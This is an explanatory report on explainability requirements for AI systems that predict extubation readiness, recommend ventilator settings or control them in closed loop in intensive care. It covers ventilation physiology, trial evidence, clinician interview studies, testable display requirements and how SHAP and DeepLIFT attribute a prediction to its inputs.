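# Explainability requirements for AI decision support in intensive-care mechanical ventilation

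## Ventilator settings, the AI systems that advise on them, and what an explanation is

A mechanical ventilator moves gas into and out of the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. In intensive care the gas usually passes through a tube in the windpipe, and roughly 30–50% of critically ill patients need this invasive form of support (Bakos, Szabó and colleagues, *Machine learning models predicting extubation success in mechanically ventilated patients*, 2026). Clinicians decide how large each breath is, how much oxygen it carries and when the patient can come off the ventilator. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now forecast whether a patient is ready to breathe alone, some propose settings, and some change the settings themselves. An explainability requirement specifies what such a system must show beyond its output so that bedside clinicians, regulators and researchers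 can judge whether to rely on it.

### What clinicians set and what they measure

The ventilator pushes gas into the lungs under pressure, then lets the elastic recoil of the lungs and chest wall push it out. Clinicians set some of the quantities involved and can only observe others.

| Term | Meaning | Set or measured |
|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume | Volume of gas in one breath, often in millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight | Depends on the mode |
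| Respiratory rate | Breaths per minute | Set, though many patients add breaths of their own |
| PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure) | Pressure that remains in the airways after breathing out and helps keep the air sacs open | Set |
| Inspired oxygen fraction (FiO₂) | Share of oxygen in the gas, from 21% (room air) to 100% | Set |
| Plateau pressure | Airway pressure during a short pause at the end of a breath in, when gas has stopped flowing | Measured |
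| Driving pressure | Plateau pressure minus PEEP | Calculated |
| Blood gases | Oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity in a sample of arterial blood | Measured from time to time |

Predicted body weight is calculated from height and sex, because lung size depends on those and not on body fat. The ventilator mode determines which quantity the clinician sets and which one results. In volume control, the clinician sets the tidal volume, and the pressure depends on how stiff the lungs are. In pressure control, the clinician sets the pressure, and the tidal volume varies with lung stiffness. In pressure support, the patient starts each breath and the ventilator adds pressure to assist it.

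Driving pressure matters because it reflects both the size of a breath and how easily the lungs stretch. Dividing tidal volume by driving pressure gives compliance, the measure of that stretch. For example, a patient with a predicted body weight of 66 kg who receives 6 mL/kg gets a tidal volume of about 400 mL. If the plateau pressure is 25 cmH₂O and PEEP is 10 cmH₂O, the driving pressure is the difference, 15 cmH₂O, and compliance is about 27 mL/cmH₂O. *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback to improve lung-protective ventilation in patients with ARDS* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the normal range as 80–100 mL/cmH₂O. In a healthy lung, the same breath would produce a driving pressure of 4 or 5 cmH₂O.

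Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look on a screen. Pressure control often gives no direct plateau reading, so *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the peak pressure instead to calculate driving pressure. Blood gases are measured hours apart. Between samples, clinicians watch the oxygen saturation from a skin sensor (SpO₂) and the carbon dioxide in exhaled gas, and otherwise rely on the last result. These gaps carry over into the hospital records used to train models. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* (Theilen, Huhle and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained on three public databases, and in one of them the availability of driving pressure was only 61.4%.

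The settings also involve trade-offs. A smaller tidal volume protects the lung, but carbon dioxide builds up unless the respiratory rate rises. More PEEP can improve oxygenation, but it raises the pressure in the chest and can lower blood pressure. So a setting is rarely correct on its own, and advice about one usually implies a judgement about several.

### How ventilation does harm

The pressure that keeps a patient alive can also damage the lungs, an effect clinicians call ventilator-induced lung injury. Large breaths overstretch the air sacs, and too little PEEP lets them collapse and reopen with every breath, which also injures them. The risk is high in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe failure of both lungs, because only part of the lung still takes in air and that part receives the whole breath. Su and colleagues cite the ARMA trial, in which limiting tidal volume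 to 6 mL/kg and plateau pressure to 30 cmH₂O lowered mortality by about nine percentage points. Their own targets are a tidal volume below 8 mL/kg, driving pressure below 15 cmH₂O, plateau pressure below 30 cmH₂O and mechanical power (the energy delivered to the lungs each minute) below 17 joules.

Practice often falls short of such limits. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which only about 37–42% of patients received lung-protective ventilation. Theilen and colleagues list gaps in expertise, short staffing and fatigue at night among the causes. These problems are the usual argument for automated help, but they are also the conditions under which people will read its explanations.

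Poor timing also harms patients. Weaning, the gradual withdrawal of ventilator support, ends with extubation, the removal of the breathing tube. Before extubation, clinicians usually run a spontaneous breathing trial, in which they reduce support to little or nothing and watch whether the patient copes. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal of a large trial of automated ventilation, gives the pass criteria for the comparison group. For at least 30 minutes, the patient had to breathe fewer than 35 times a minute, keep oxygen saturation above 90%, show a rise of less than 20% in heart rate and blood pressure, and have no anxiety or sweating. Hospitals do not all run the same test. The IntelliLung protocol sets both pressure support and PEEP to zero, whereas the automated test in ACTiVE left each at 5 cmH₂O. A system that takes "passed the breathing trial" as an input should therefore make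 clear which test that refers to.

A patient whose breathing tube comes out too early may go into respiratory failure and need it put back, while leaving it in too long prolongs the risk of pneumonia, airway injury and muscle weakness. *AI prediction of extubation success within a novel three-stage liberation framework* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10–20% of extubation attempts fail, and that ventilator-associated pneumonia affects up to 28% of ventilated patients and kills 20–50% of those who get it. The failure rate depends heavily on how researchers define failure. It ranged from 5.1% to 34.4% across the 26 studies that Bakos and colleagues reviewed, partly because some researchers counted only reinsertion of the tube and others also counted death or support through a mask. A failed extubation is evident within days, but a delayed one is harder to detect because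 no record marks the day when the patient could have come off the ventilator.

### Who makes the change: predictors, recommenders and closed-loop controllers

AI systems for ventilation differ most in who changes the ventilator settings. A predictor estimates the chance of an event, such as successful extubation, and leaves the clinician to decide what to do. A recommender proposes settings, which a clinician accepts, changes or refuses. A closed-loop controller measures the patient and changes the settings itself, within limits that clinicians set. A clinician can catch an error by a predictor or recommender before it reaches the patient, but most checking of a controller happens after it has changed the settings.

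Chen and colleagues' prototype predictor gave a 66-year-old man a 35.1% chance of needing neither the tube nor mask ventilation for 48 hours after extubation. His doctor would need to check that the values behind the score were current and that "success" was defined this way, and to know how often a low score is right. In the hospital's test data, only 23% of the model's predictions of failure were correct. A low score from this model is therefore a reason to reassess the patient, but a weak reason to leave the tube in.

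The platform that Su and colleagues are testing uses fixed rules to advise on settings. When tidal volume exceeds 8 mL/kg of predicted body weight, it prompts staff to consider reducing it. Su and colleagues name severe metabolic acidosis as a situation in which clinicians may override the advice. A patient with this condition may need large breaths to clear carbon dioxide and keep the blood from becoming more acidic. To decide whether to follow the prompt, the clinician must be able to see what height was used to calculate predicted body weight, whether the limit was exceeded for one breath or for an hour, and whether the prompt takes the latest blood acidity into account.

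INTELLiVENT-ASV, the controller in the ACTiVE trial, adjusts oxygen and PEEP to keep SpO₂ within a target range. If the sensor reads falsely low, a controller of this type could add oxygen or pressure the patient does not need. A nurse who finds the oxygen at 70% needs to know which reading led to the change, whether it is believable, what limits are in force and how to take over. Unreliable oximetry is a practical concern, and the investigators excluded patients who had it, for example because of carbon monoxide in the blood.

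### What an explanation is, and what it is not

An explanation is information given to a person, beyond the output itself, about why the system produced that output or how far to rely on it. "Poor oxygenation lowered the score" is an explanation of the first kind. "The blood gas behind this advice is seven hours old" is of the second kind, and may be more useful at the bedside even though it gives no reason for the advice.

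Writers on medical AI have never settled on how to use the terms "explainability", "transparency" and "interpretability", and often use them interchangeably. Distinguishing them is useful because a system can have one without the others.

Transparency concerns what the developer discloses about the system as a whole, including its purpose, training data, code and known weaknesses. IntelliLung is fairly transparent. Theilen and colleagues describe the 10,057 intensive-care stays in the training set, have published the source code and promise to release the data. These disclosures would not tell a nurse why the system proposes a PEEP of 10 instead of 8 for a particular patient.

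A model is interpretable if a person can follow its computation from input to output, as anyone can with the rule about 8 mL/kg. Chen and colleagues got their best results from a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, which nobody can follow by eye. They therefore ran a second calculation, called SHAP, that credits each input with a share of the prediction. An after-the-fact explanation of this type may or may not have fidelity, meaning a close match with what the model computes.

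An explanation cannot supply validation, which is evidence that a system's outputs are accurate or that using them helps patients. A system can explain faithfully how it arrived at bad advice, and a well-validated system may offer no explanation. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, accepts that explanations may help clinicians review a recommendation but warns that an explanation given after the fact can be plausible without being causally faithful. This is a hazard in ventilation, where "high driving pressure, low compliance" would sound physiologically plausible to any intensivist even if the advice were wrong.

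### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the clinician's behaviour once the advice appears. Appropriate reliance means accepting sound advice and overriding unsound advice, where an override is a decision to refuse, change or reverse what the system recommends or does. Over-reliance means accepting advice that the clinician should have overridden. The opposite error is refusing sound advice, which loses any benefit the system could have provided.

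A made-up example shows why the two need to be measured separately. Suppose a recommender makes 100 proposals, of which 85 are sound and 15 are unsound. A clinician who trusts it completely accepts them all, so she is right 85 times and over-relies 15 times. A more sceptical colleague accepts 75 of the sound proposals and 3 of the unsound ones, so he is right 87 times and accepts a fifth as many unsound proposals. An explanation that persuaded him to accept everything would raise his trust score and acceptance rate but make his decisions worse.

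Acceptance rates from real wards need the same caution. Patel, Mumby and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the advice of a physiological-model/digital twin-based decision*, report that clinicians applied about 60% of a ventilator recommender's advice. Readers cannot tell from that figure alone whether the clinicians were right to reject the other 40%.

### How far these systems have reached patients by late 2026

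Much of the published evidence comes from retrospective studies, in which researchers run a system on the records of patients already treated. These studies can show that a predictor would have been accurate, or that patients did better when their care happened to resemble a recommender's advice, but they cannot rule out that those patients were less ill to begin with. In a prospective trial, the system runs on new patients, and if the trial is randomised, the patients whose care it influences are chosen at random. In a silent trial, which falls between the two, the system runs live but clinicians never see its output.

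Many retrospective studies have tested predictors, but few studies have tested them in clinical practice. Bakos and colleagues pooled results for 47 models and found an AUC of 0.88 for conventional machine learning. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Only five of the 26 studies they reviewed tested a model on outside data, and Bakos and colleagues judged the field unready for routine use. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (Gupta, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) covered studies up to January 2025 and found six tools that researchers had compared with usual care in real clinical settings, four of them for weaning. Only one of the four weaning studies was randomised. It enrolled 312 patients who had already spent at least 21 days on a ventilator,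 and ventilation was 5.2 days shorter in the group with the tool.

The other three weaning studies came from a single centre in Taiwan and compared patients before and after the tool's introduction, so other changes over that period could explain any differences. Chen and colleagues credit an earlier dashboard of theirs with cutting intubation time by about 21 hours. This figure appears to match one of these studies, which estimated a reduction of 0.89 days, with a confidence interval from 2.8 days shorter to one day longer. In one study, only a quarter of intensive-care physicians said they used the tool regularly. None of the six studies reported whether the AI had made errors, so the absence of reported errors is not evidence of safety.

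Recommenders that learn from patient records are further from clinical use. On 1 October 2026 Lee and colleagues published VentPilot, which learned from past treatment records to recommend settings. Patients whose care more closely resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a Seoul group of 283 and 3.1 more in a Mayo Clinic group of 1,011. Those differences are large, but Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) stresses that nobody had assigned a patient to VentPilot-guided care. Yu and colleagues tested their recommender on past data and on 98 simulated patients. IntelliLung is a step closer to clinical use, with a silent trial whose protocol, published in September 2026, plans for 530 patients. The trial's main measure is the share of time that clinicians' settings fall within the recommended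 range, which shows agreement with current practice rather than benefit to patients.

Recommenders built on physiological equations or fixed rules have gone further, reaching clinical trials, with modest results. Patel and colleagues randomised 95 patients with ARDS and found no significant difference in driving pressure, their main outcome. *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation* describes a trial of the same commercial system over the whole course of ventilation. That trial stopped early during the COVID-19 pandemic and found no difference in the duration of ventilation, though patients in the advice group had fewer adverse events. Su and colleagues plan to enrol 208 patients and have no results yet.

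Closed-loop controllers are already in ordinary clinical use. INTELLiVENT-ASV is available on commercial ventilators, according to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation Versus Conventional Ventilation on Duration and Quality*, and some patients in the ACTiVE trial were on it before randomisation. It is the most autonomous of these systems, but it sets the size and rate of breaths from published formulas for the work of breathing and does not depend on the hard-to-follow learned models that prompt most concerns about explanation.

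It also has the strongest evidence, though the results are mixed. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the ACTiVE trial, which compared 602 adults on the controller with 599 on conventional ventilation in seven Dutch and Swiss units. The median number of days alive and off the ventilator by day 28 was 16.7 with the controller and 16.3 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Severely low blood oxygen was less common with the controller, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The Bottom Line points out that the comparison group received expert care under a strict protocol, so the controller might compare better in a hospital with fewer specialists. The trial did not test that, and it excluded patients with severe obesity,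 restrictive lung disease or neuromuscular conditions likely to prolong ventilation.

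## Finding out who needs an explanation and for what decision

One way to choose an explanation method is to start with the decision, find out what the person making it needs to know, and only then pick a method. Developers of medical AI often start instead with the methods they already have. They train a model, run a standard tool that scores its inputs, and display the resulting chart. The chart may suit a developer looking for faults in the model but be of little use to a nurse deciding whether to leave a ventilator setting alone.

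*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) follows a Norwegian team for 18 months as it moved from standard explanation methods to testing prototypes with clinicians. The team's model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. This task is very different from managing ventilation, but in both cases clinicians already make the judgement themselves. Standard explanation methods did not satisfy the clinicians, so the team built a working application and showed three of them its predictions for nine infants, each time after they had decided on treatment. Developers revised the software between infants. The clinicians came to trust the model through a simple graph of its predictions, which let them check its assessment against their own. Sporsem and colleagues conclude that prototypes and observation are the best way to discover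 explainability requirements. One small project cannot establish that, but it does show that a team can do considerable work on explanation methods before learning what its users need.

### Studying the work before designing the tool

Human factors research, which examines how people and equipment work together, offers two established methods for finding out who needs an explanation and for what decision. One is cognitive task analysis, which breaks a job into mental steps and identifies what a person must recall, compare or judge at each step. It shows which steps are hardest and what information people need for them.

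Work domain analysis instead describes what the unit is trying to achieve, what staff and equipment it has, and what constrains them, regardless of which patient is being treated. It often produces an abstraction hierarchy, a chart with five levels that runs from the unit's purposes at the top to physical objects at the bottom. The levels above an item show why it is needed, and the levels below show what it requires. For example, staff run a spontaneous breathing trial to lower the risk of reintubation and to shorten the patient's time on the ventilator and in intensive care. To run it, they need up-to-date patient information, the right ventilator setting, and a clinician who is free and nearby. A recommendation to start a trial is therefore of little use when nobody can stay to watch, however well the patient is breathing.

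### How Hughes and colleagues analysed weaning

Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual design requirements for decision-support tools involved in weaning patients*, applied both methods to intensive care in Britain's National Health Service. They interviewed two consultants (the senior doctors who lead British units) and one registrar in the last year of training, for an hour each. They also reviewed five papers, selected from 767 search results, and guidance that the interviewees recommended. They used this material to map a typical patient's path through weaning in three stages and nine steps. They then classified the mental work involved using Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from educational research that runs from recalling facts to evaluating a decision.

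The steps in which clinicians assess the patient were the most demanding. To judge readiness for extubation, a consultant reviews the electronic record, the ventilator, the pump that delivers sedation, the patient and the state of the unit. For most of these, the consultant has to remember both the values from roughly the past 48 hours and the values expected in a patient who is ready. Some of the evidence is not in the record. The bedside nurse knows how well the patient coughs, and the physiotherapist knows how much fluid needs clearing from the lungs. A patient with a weak cough may manage at first after extubation and then fail as secretions build up. Even with the same evidence, two consultants may decide differently because they tolerate different levels of risk.

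The work domain analysis also showed how the daily timetable can delay extubation. Units typically hold three ward rounds a day, and a patient who becomes ready between rounds may have to wait for the next one. Staff rarely extubate overnight, and a consultant may postpone an extubation if the unit is busy or evening is close. Hughes and colleagues turned these findings into seven requirements.

| A weaning tool should | Reason in the work |
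|---|---|
| Be usable by several professions | Consultants set the plan, but nurses, junior doctors and physiotherapists carry out much of it |
| Make clear who uses it and when | Several people share a decision, and weaning can outlast a shift |
| Combine information on ventilation and sedation | Staff adjust both together, and both affect readiness |
| Take account of the patient's trajectory | A patient who looks ready now may have been unstable yesterday |
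| Alert staff when the trajectory changes | Patients improve or worsen between ward rounds |
| Allow for pain and stamina | Fast weaning can exhaust a patient whose recorded values look good |
| Allow for time of day and staffing | Patients need close monitoring after extubation |

Hughes and colleagues connect the first of these directly to explanation, arguing that a tool should tailor its explanations to the user's role and knowledge and show users how it is adapting to them. The other requirements affect explanations too. If a tool accounts for staffing, for instance, the output "not ready" becomes ambiguous, because the physician cannot tell whether the patient needs more time or the unit needs more nurses. If it uses the patient's trajectory, the display has to show what period that covers. If it has no information about cough strength, users need to know that before they treat its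 output as a full assessment.

Hughes and colleagues did not watch anyone wean a patient, and they interviewed no nurses or physiotherapists, although their first requirement concerns those groups. They found their interviewees through a clinician on the team. They advise caution in applying the results outside Britain. They also did not build a tool, so whether meeting the seven requirements would improve decisions is still untested.

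Other researchers have asked staff to perform the task itself. In *Capturing Requirements for a Data Annotation Tool for Intensive Care* (2023), clinicians marked periods of weaning on printed sheets of patient data, and the investigators looked for differences in how staff in different roles did this. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* describes a survey of 95 clinicians in a neurological intensive care unit, conducted at the start of a project to develop a tool for predicting a complication of brain haemorrhage. The survey presented a patient with ambiguous symptoms and asked how the clinicians would assess the risk without the tool, and then what they would do with it. Developers of ventilator systems could ask the same two questions to learn how clinicians decide now and how they expect a tool to change that.

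### Four requirements from psychology

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2023) took a more theoretical approach in *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems*. They treated appropriate reliance as the purpose of an explanation and drew on research into how experts make decisions and how people communicate. Their team, based mainly at the University of York, overlaps heavily with the one behind the weaning study.

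Experts tend to use few pieces of information. In the studies that Jia and colleagues cite, radiologists relied on two to six and pathologists on one to four. Experts differ from novices mainly in which information they select. Experts are less good at ignoring irrelevant information once they have been shown it, and it can make their decisions worse, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Experts also group related facts into chunks. An intensivist looking at blood acidity and carbon dioxide is likely to ask whether the patient's acid–base balance is acceptable rather than weigh each number separately.

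Jia and colleagues use the philosopher Paul Grice's work on communication. Grice held that people in conversation cooperate to share meaning, and he described four maxims: say enough (quantity), say what is true (quality), keep to what is relevant (relation) and be clear (manner).

The requirement to provide salient and timely information comes from the research on few cues and dilution, together with the maxims of quantity, quality and relation. An explanation should show only the few findings that matter for this patient. To be timely, it must also use current data and reach the user while the decision is still open. The support for timeliness is weaker, because none of the research on cues or dilution concerns timing. The ward-round timetable that Hughes and colleagues describe is better evidence for timeliness.

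Jia and colleagues also ask for several types of explanation because explanations need to be understandable. Feature importance scores how much each input affected the model's output, so a clinician can check whether the model relied on sensible inputs. A counterfactual explanation shows which inputs would have to differ, and by how much, for the output to change. It suits a clinician who wants to know what is keeping a patient from progressing.

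The requirement for several levels of abstraction is based on how experts chunk information and recognise patterns. Jia and colleagues, for example, grouped 25 inputs to their own extubation model under headings such as oxygenation and acid–base balance. The last requirement is interaction, because experts differ in the information they use and because a listener who has not understood something in conversation can ask for more. A clinician should likewise be able to ask a system for more or less detail.

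All four requirements are supported by argument rather than by tests. The research on cues, dilution and chunking is experimental, but much of it dates from the 1960s and 1970s and concerns people working without AI. Jia and colleagues planned experiments with clinicians but had no results to report.

The requirements also conflict. Extra types, levels and interactive features all add information, while the dilution effect is a reason to remove it. Defining "salient" as the few cues experts habitually use is also a problem, because experts can overlook things. Suppose a physician has overlooked a rising need for blood-pressure drugs that strongly lowered the predicted chance of success. An explanation limited to the cues physicians usually check would leave it out in the very case where an explanation could have helped most. Designers therefore need to include inputs that strongly affected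 the output, even when clinicians would not normally look for them.

### What intensive-care staff say they want

For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed four nurses and three resident doctors from a teaching hospital in Bristol, in two online groups for about 35 minutes each. The groups discussed two invented patients. Neither patient was still on a ventilator, and much of the discussion was about when to discharge people from intensive care, so the findings apply to ventilation only indirectly. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the results under three themes.

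One theme was the range of factors behind a decision. A blood pressure that is normal for most people is abnormal for some groups of patients, so participants wanted to see trends and context alongside single values. They also relied on "end-of-bed" information, which clinicians get by looking at the patient. Delirium, for example, can be obvious at the bedside but hard to find in the data. The availability of beds and staff also affected decisions. Clark and colleagues recommend that systems present explanations alongside this kind of information, because physiology is only part of what clinicians consider.

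Another theme was the difficulty of sharing decisions about complicated patients. Teams change with every shift, and incoming staff want to get to know a patient before committing to a decision. Colleagues catch each other's oversights, such as a missed drug or abnormal blood test. One nurse said that if the vital signs suggested a patient no longer needed the ventilator, the team would have to give a reason for continuing. The clinician who reads an explanation may therefore have to defend a decision to someone else. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) heard similar views from ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six of them in intensive care. They saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which inputs led to a prediction and how certain it was, but saw little use for examples of similar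 past patients when time was short.

The remaining theme was what an AI system should offer. One doctor was uncomfortable with a system that recommended actions and preferred to see the data and decide. Another said a list of factors supporting discharge would earn more trust than a repeated statement that the patient could be discharged. Participants asked for a short summary, with more detail available in one click, inside software they already use. They also saw a risk that a clinician who is shown three options might never think of a fourth.

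This preference for evidence over advice fits an approach called evaluative AI, which Sporsem and colleagues use to interpret their case. An evaluative system presents the evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the clinician. This takes more effort, so it suits serious decisions that allow some time for thought, such as most planned extubations, but not the response to a sudden fall in oxygen. It is also an awkward fit for a recommender, which is designed to propose settings. A workable compromise is for the recommender to show the strongest evidence against its proposal next to the proposal.

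The interviews record what people expect to want, which may differ from what helps them. One doctor thought mistaken advice would cause little trouble because the team would note it and "respectfully ignore it". Only an experiment with mistaken advice can show whether clinicians do that. Clark and colleagues interviewed no consultants, the group that dominated the weaning study's sample. Together, the two studies included ten British clinicians.

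Clinicians also disagree about how important explanations are. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) reports conflicting views among future users of IntelliLung, the ventilator recommender now in a silent trial. The team then showed users mock-ups of 17 types of explanation and kept five, based only on user preference. This was a sensible way to shorten the list, but it cannot show which of the five would help a nurse or physician notice a bad recommendation.

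### Who is deciding what

Jung and colleagues identified two main user groups for IntelliLung: resident physicians and intensive-care nurses who are authorized to change ventilator settings. Later interface sessions suggested that the two groups want different amounts of detail. In North America, respiratory therapists do much of the work of adjusting ventilators. Some people who never operate the ventilator also need explanations.

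| User | Decision | Question an explanation must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Whether to extubate, or whether to accept proposed settings | Which findings support this output, which count against it, and what information is missing? |
| Nurse or respiratory therapist | Whether to carry out a change, leave an automatic change in place, or take over and call for help | What changed, which reading led to it, and is that reading believable? |
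| Regulator | Whether to permit the system for a stated use | For which patients is the output reliable, and can the intended users recognise when it is wrong? |
| Incident investigator | What contributed to harm and what has to change | What data did the system have, what did it display, and what did staff do next? |
| Researcher | Whether to revise the model or test it further | Does the model depend on patterns that will hold in another hospital? |
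| Patient's family | Whether the plan fits what the patient would want | Why does the team advise this, how sure is it, and what part did the system play? |

The interviews support the first two rows most directly. The researchers interviewed only clinicians, so the other rows are inferred from the jobs and circumstances of the people concerned. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, a viewpoint article on critical care, gives some support for separating the groups. It notes that engineers want to understand a model's inner workings to correct faults, while clinicians care about whether its outputs are clinically relevant. One of its examples is a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. A researcher needs to know this because the prediction could fail wherever visiting habits differ. The article also points out that patients and families cannot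 give informed consent to care they do not understand, and that clinicians can explain a decision better if they know the reasons for it.

A single event can raise several of these questions. Suppose a falsely low sensor reading leads a closed-loop controller to raise the oxygen at 3 a.m. The nurse needs to see the suspect reading within seconds. At the morning round, the physician sees eight hours of high oxygen and has to work out whether the patient deteriorated or the sensor was wrong. If the patient is harmed, an investigator will want to know what the nurse's screen showed at 3 a.m., and the system must have stored that information for anyone to recover it. Neither a clearer bedside display nor a complete log would meet both the nurse's and the investigator's needs.

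### Turning "the system shall be explainable" into three checks

A purchaser or regulator cannot tell whether a product meets the requirement "the system shall be explainable". Sporsem and colleagues review two definitions that help. Köhl and colleagues proposed in 2019 that an explainability requirement should specify the target group, the context and the aspect of the system that needs explaining. Chazette and colleagues added that the information must enable the target group to understand that aspect in that context. An evaluator can tell from such a requirement whom to test and roughly what to ask them.

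For ventilation, the following three requirements could replace the vague sentence. The numbers are illustrative, and in a real specification they would depend on the harm a failure could cause.

1. When a physician considers extubation on a ward round, the predictor shows the three findings that most raised its estimate, the three that most lowered it, and the age of each measurement. To check this, testers give physicians simulated cases in which one important value is out of date. The display passes if nine out of ten physicians identify the old value within 30 seconds.
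2. When a closed-loop controller changes the oxygen, it shows the bedside nurse the reading that led to the change, the limits in force and the way to take manual control. To check this, testers feed the controller a falsely low oxygen saturation in a simulator. The display passes if nine out of ten nurses name the reading, compare it with another sign and take over or call for help within two minutes.
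3. For an investigator who reviews an event weeks later, the system stores every output with its inputs, the software version, the explanation as displayed and the user's response. To check this, someone outside the development team picks 20 past outputs at random. The system passes if that person can reconstruct what the user saw in all 20.

Researchers often use questionnaires for this kind of evaluation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects examples, including questions on whether a module was relevant to the task and whether an explanation would help users justify a decision to patients and colleagues. Questionnaires can reveal a confusing display early and cheaply, but they record opinions, which is why the checks above count what people do.

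The first requirement also needs a fidelity check, which no clinician can perform at the bedside. Testers have to change the inputs and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

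## Explaining a prediction that a patient can breathe without the ventilator

Before proposing their four requirements, the York researchers built a model to predict whether a patient is ready for extubation and published two kinds of explanation for one of its predictions. Newer models have since appeared, but developers still use the same types of explanation, and the published example shows what a clinician can and cannot learn from each.

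### The York extubation model

*Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that takes 25 inputs from a patient's record every hour, including age, heart rate, oxygen fraction, PEEP, blood gases, sedation level and the result of any spontaneous breathing trial. It outputs the probability that the patient will stay intubated for the next hour, so a high number means "not ready" and a number below 0.5 means "ready". The model is a convolutional neural network with four layers of learned numerical filters and a further layer of 128 units that combines their results, and nobody can follow its computation by eye.

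The training data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The researchers started with 8,860 admissions and kept 2,299. They excluded 4,643 because at least one of the 25 inputs was missing or plainly wrong. They also removed patients who died in hospital and 249 whose extubation failed, because a failure might mean the tube had come out too early and the timing was a bad example to learn from.

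Training a model only on successful extubations is a reasonable way to teach it good timing, but it changes what the prediction means. The model learned to recognise the hours in which Boston clinicians extubated patients who went on to do well. Because the training data contained no failed extubations, the model could not learn what separates success from failure, and no explanation method can add that information.

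The researchers also filled gaps in the hourly records by carrying the last value forward or, if there was none, by using the next recorded value, which a live system would not have. When values are carried forward, an explanation may attribute a prediction to a blood gas result that is many hours old, which is one reason to display the age of each measurement.

On 231 admissions held back for testing, the model had an accuracy of 86% and an AUC of 0.94. Later models mostly address the harder question of whether an extubation will succeed, and Bakos and colleagues found AUCs from 0.59 to 0.98 across published models. The predictor that Chen and colleagues published in January 2026 had an AUC of 0.861. *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes* (Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.752 for 3,243 patients in Seattle,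 a fifth of whom died or needed the ventilator again within seven days. In the master's thesis *Predicting Extubation Failure in Intensive Care*, Yoosoofsah (2024) got only about 0.6 with 4,701 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to York's database, and blamed the filled-in values.

These scores are hard to compare because they depend on which patients are in the data. When Chaiken and colleagues included patients who had spent at least one hour on the ventilator, rather than at least 24, the AUC of the same type of model rose from 0.752 to 0.796. Patients who spend little time on the ventilator, many of them after surgery, are easier to classify, but they are also the patients clinicians need the least help with.

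### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Most developers who explain their extubation models' predictions use feature importance, and SHAP is a common way to calculate it. SHAP divides the change in a prediction among the model's inputs, using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

A made-up model estimates the probability that a patient still needs the ventilator from two inputs, oxygen fraction and PEEP. Its output is 0.30 with neither input, 0.60 with oxygen fraction alone, 0.50 with PEEP alone and 0.70 with both, so together the inputs raise the output by 0.40. Each input's share of that increase depends on which one is added first, so the Shapley rule averages its share over both orders.

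| Order | Oxygen fraction adds | PEEP adds |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen fraction first | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 |
| PEEP first | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two shares add up to 0.40, the whole change. For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those inputs. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. With two inputs, both weights are one half, which gives the averages in the table.

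Twenty-five inputs form about 33.6 million different sets, so software usually estimates the shares or uses the model's structure to simplify the calculation. A trained model also cannot run with an input missing, so to work out the output "without PEEP", the software typically fills in PEEP values from other patients and averages the results.

Jia and colleagues used a different method, DeepLIFT, which was designed for neural networks. DeepLIFT compares the patient with a single reference case. It measures how much the activity of each unit in the network differs between the two, then passes those differences back through the layers until each input has a score. This takes only one backward pass, so the scores can appear with the prediction. The scores are additive, like Shapley values, but DeepLIFT does not try the inputs in different orders. Its results depend heavily on the reference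 case the developer picks.

The reference for the York model was an imaginary patient with the lowest value of every input in the dataset, for whom the model's output was 0.13. Across the data, high oxygen fraction, ventilator mode, peak pressure and PEEP pushed the output towards staying intubated, while sedation score and a passed breathing trial pushed it towards extubation. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero, which the researchers took as a sign that the model does not rely on sensitive attributes. This is somewhat reassuring, but other inputs could still carry the same information.

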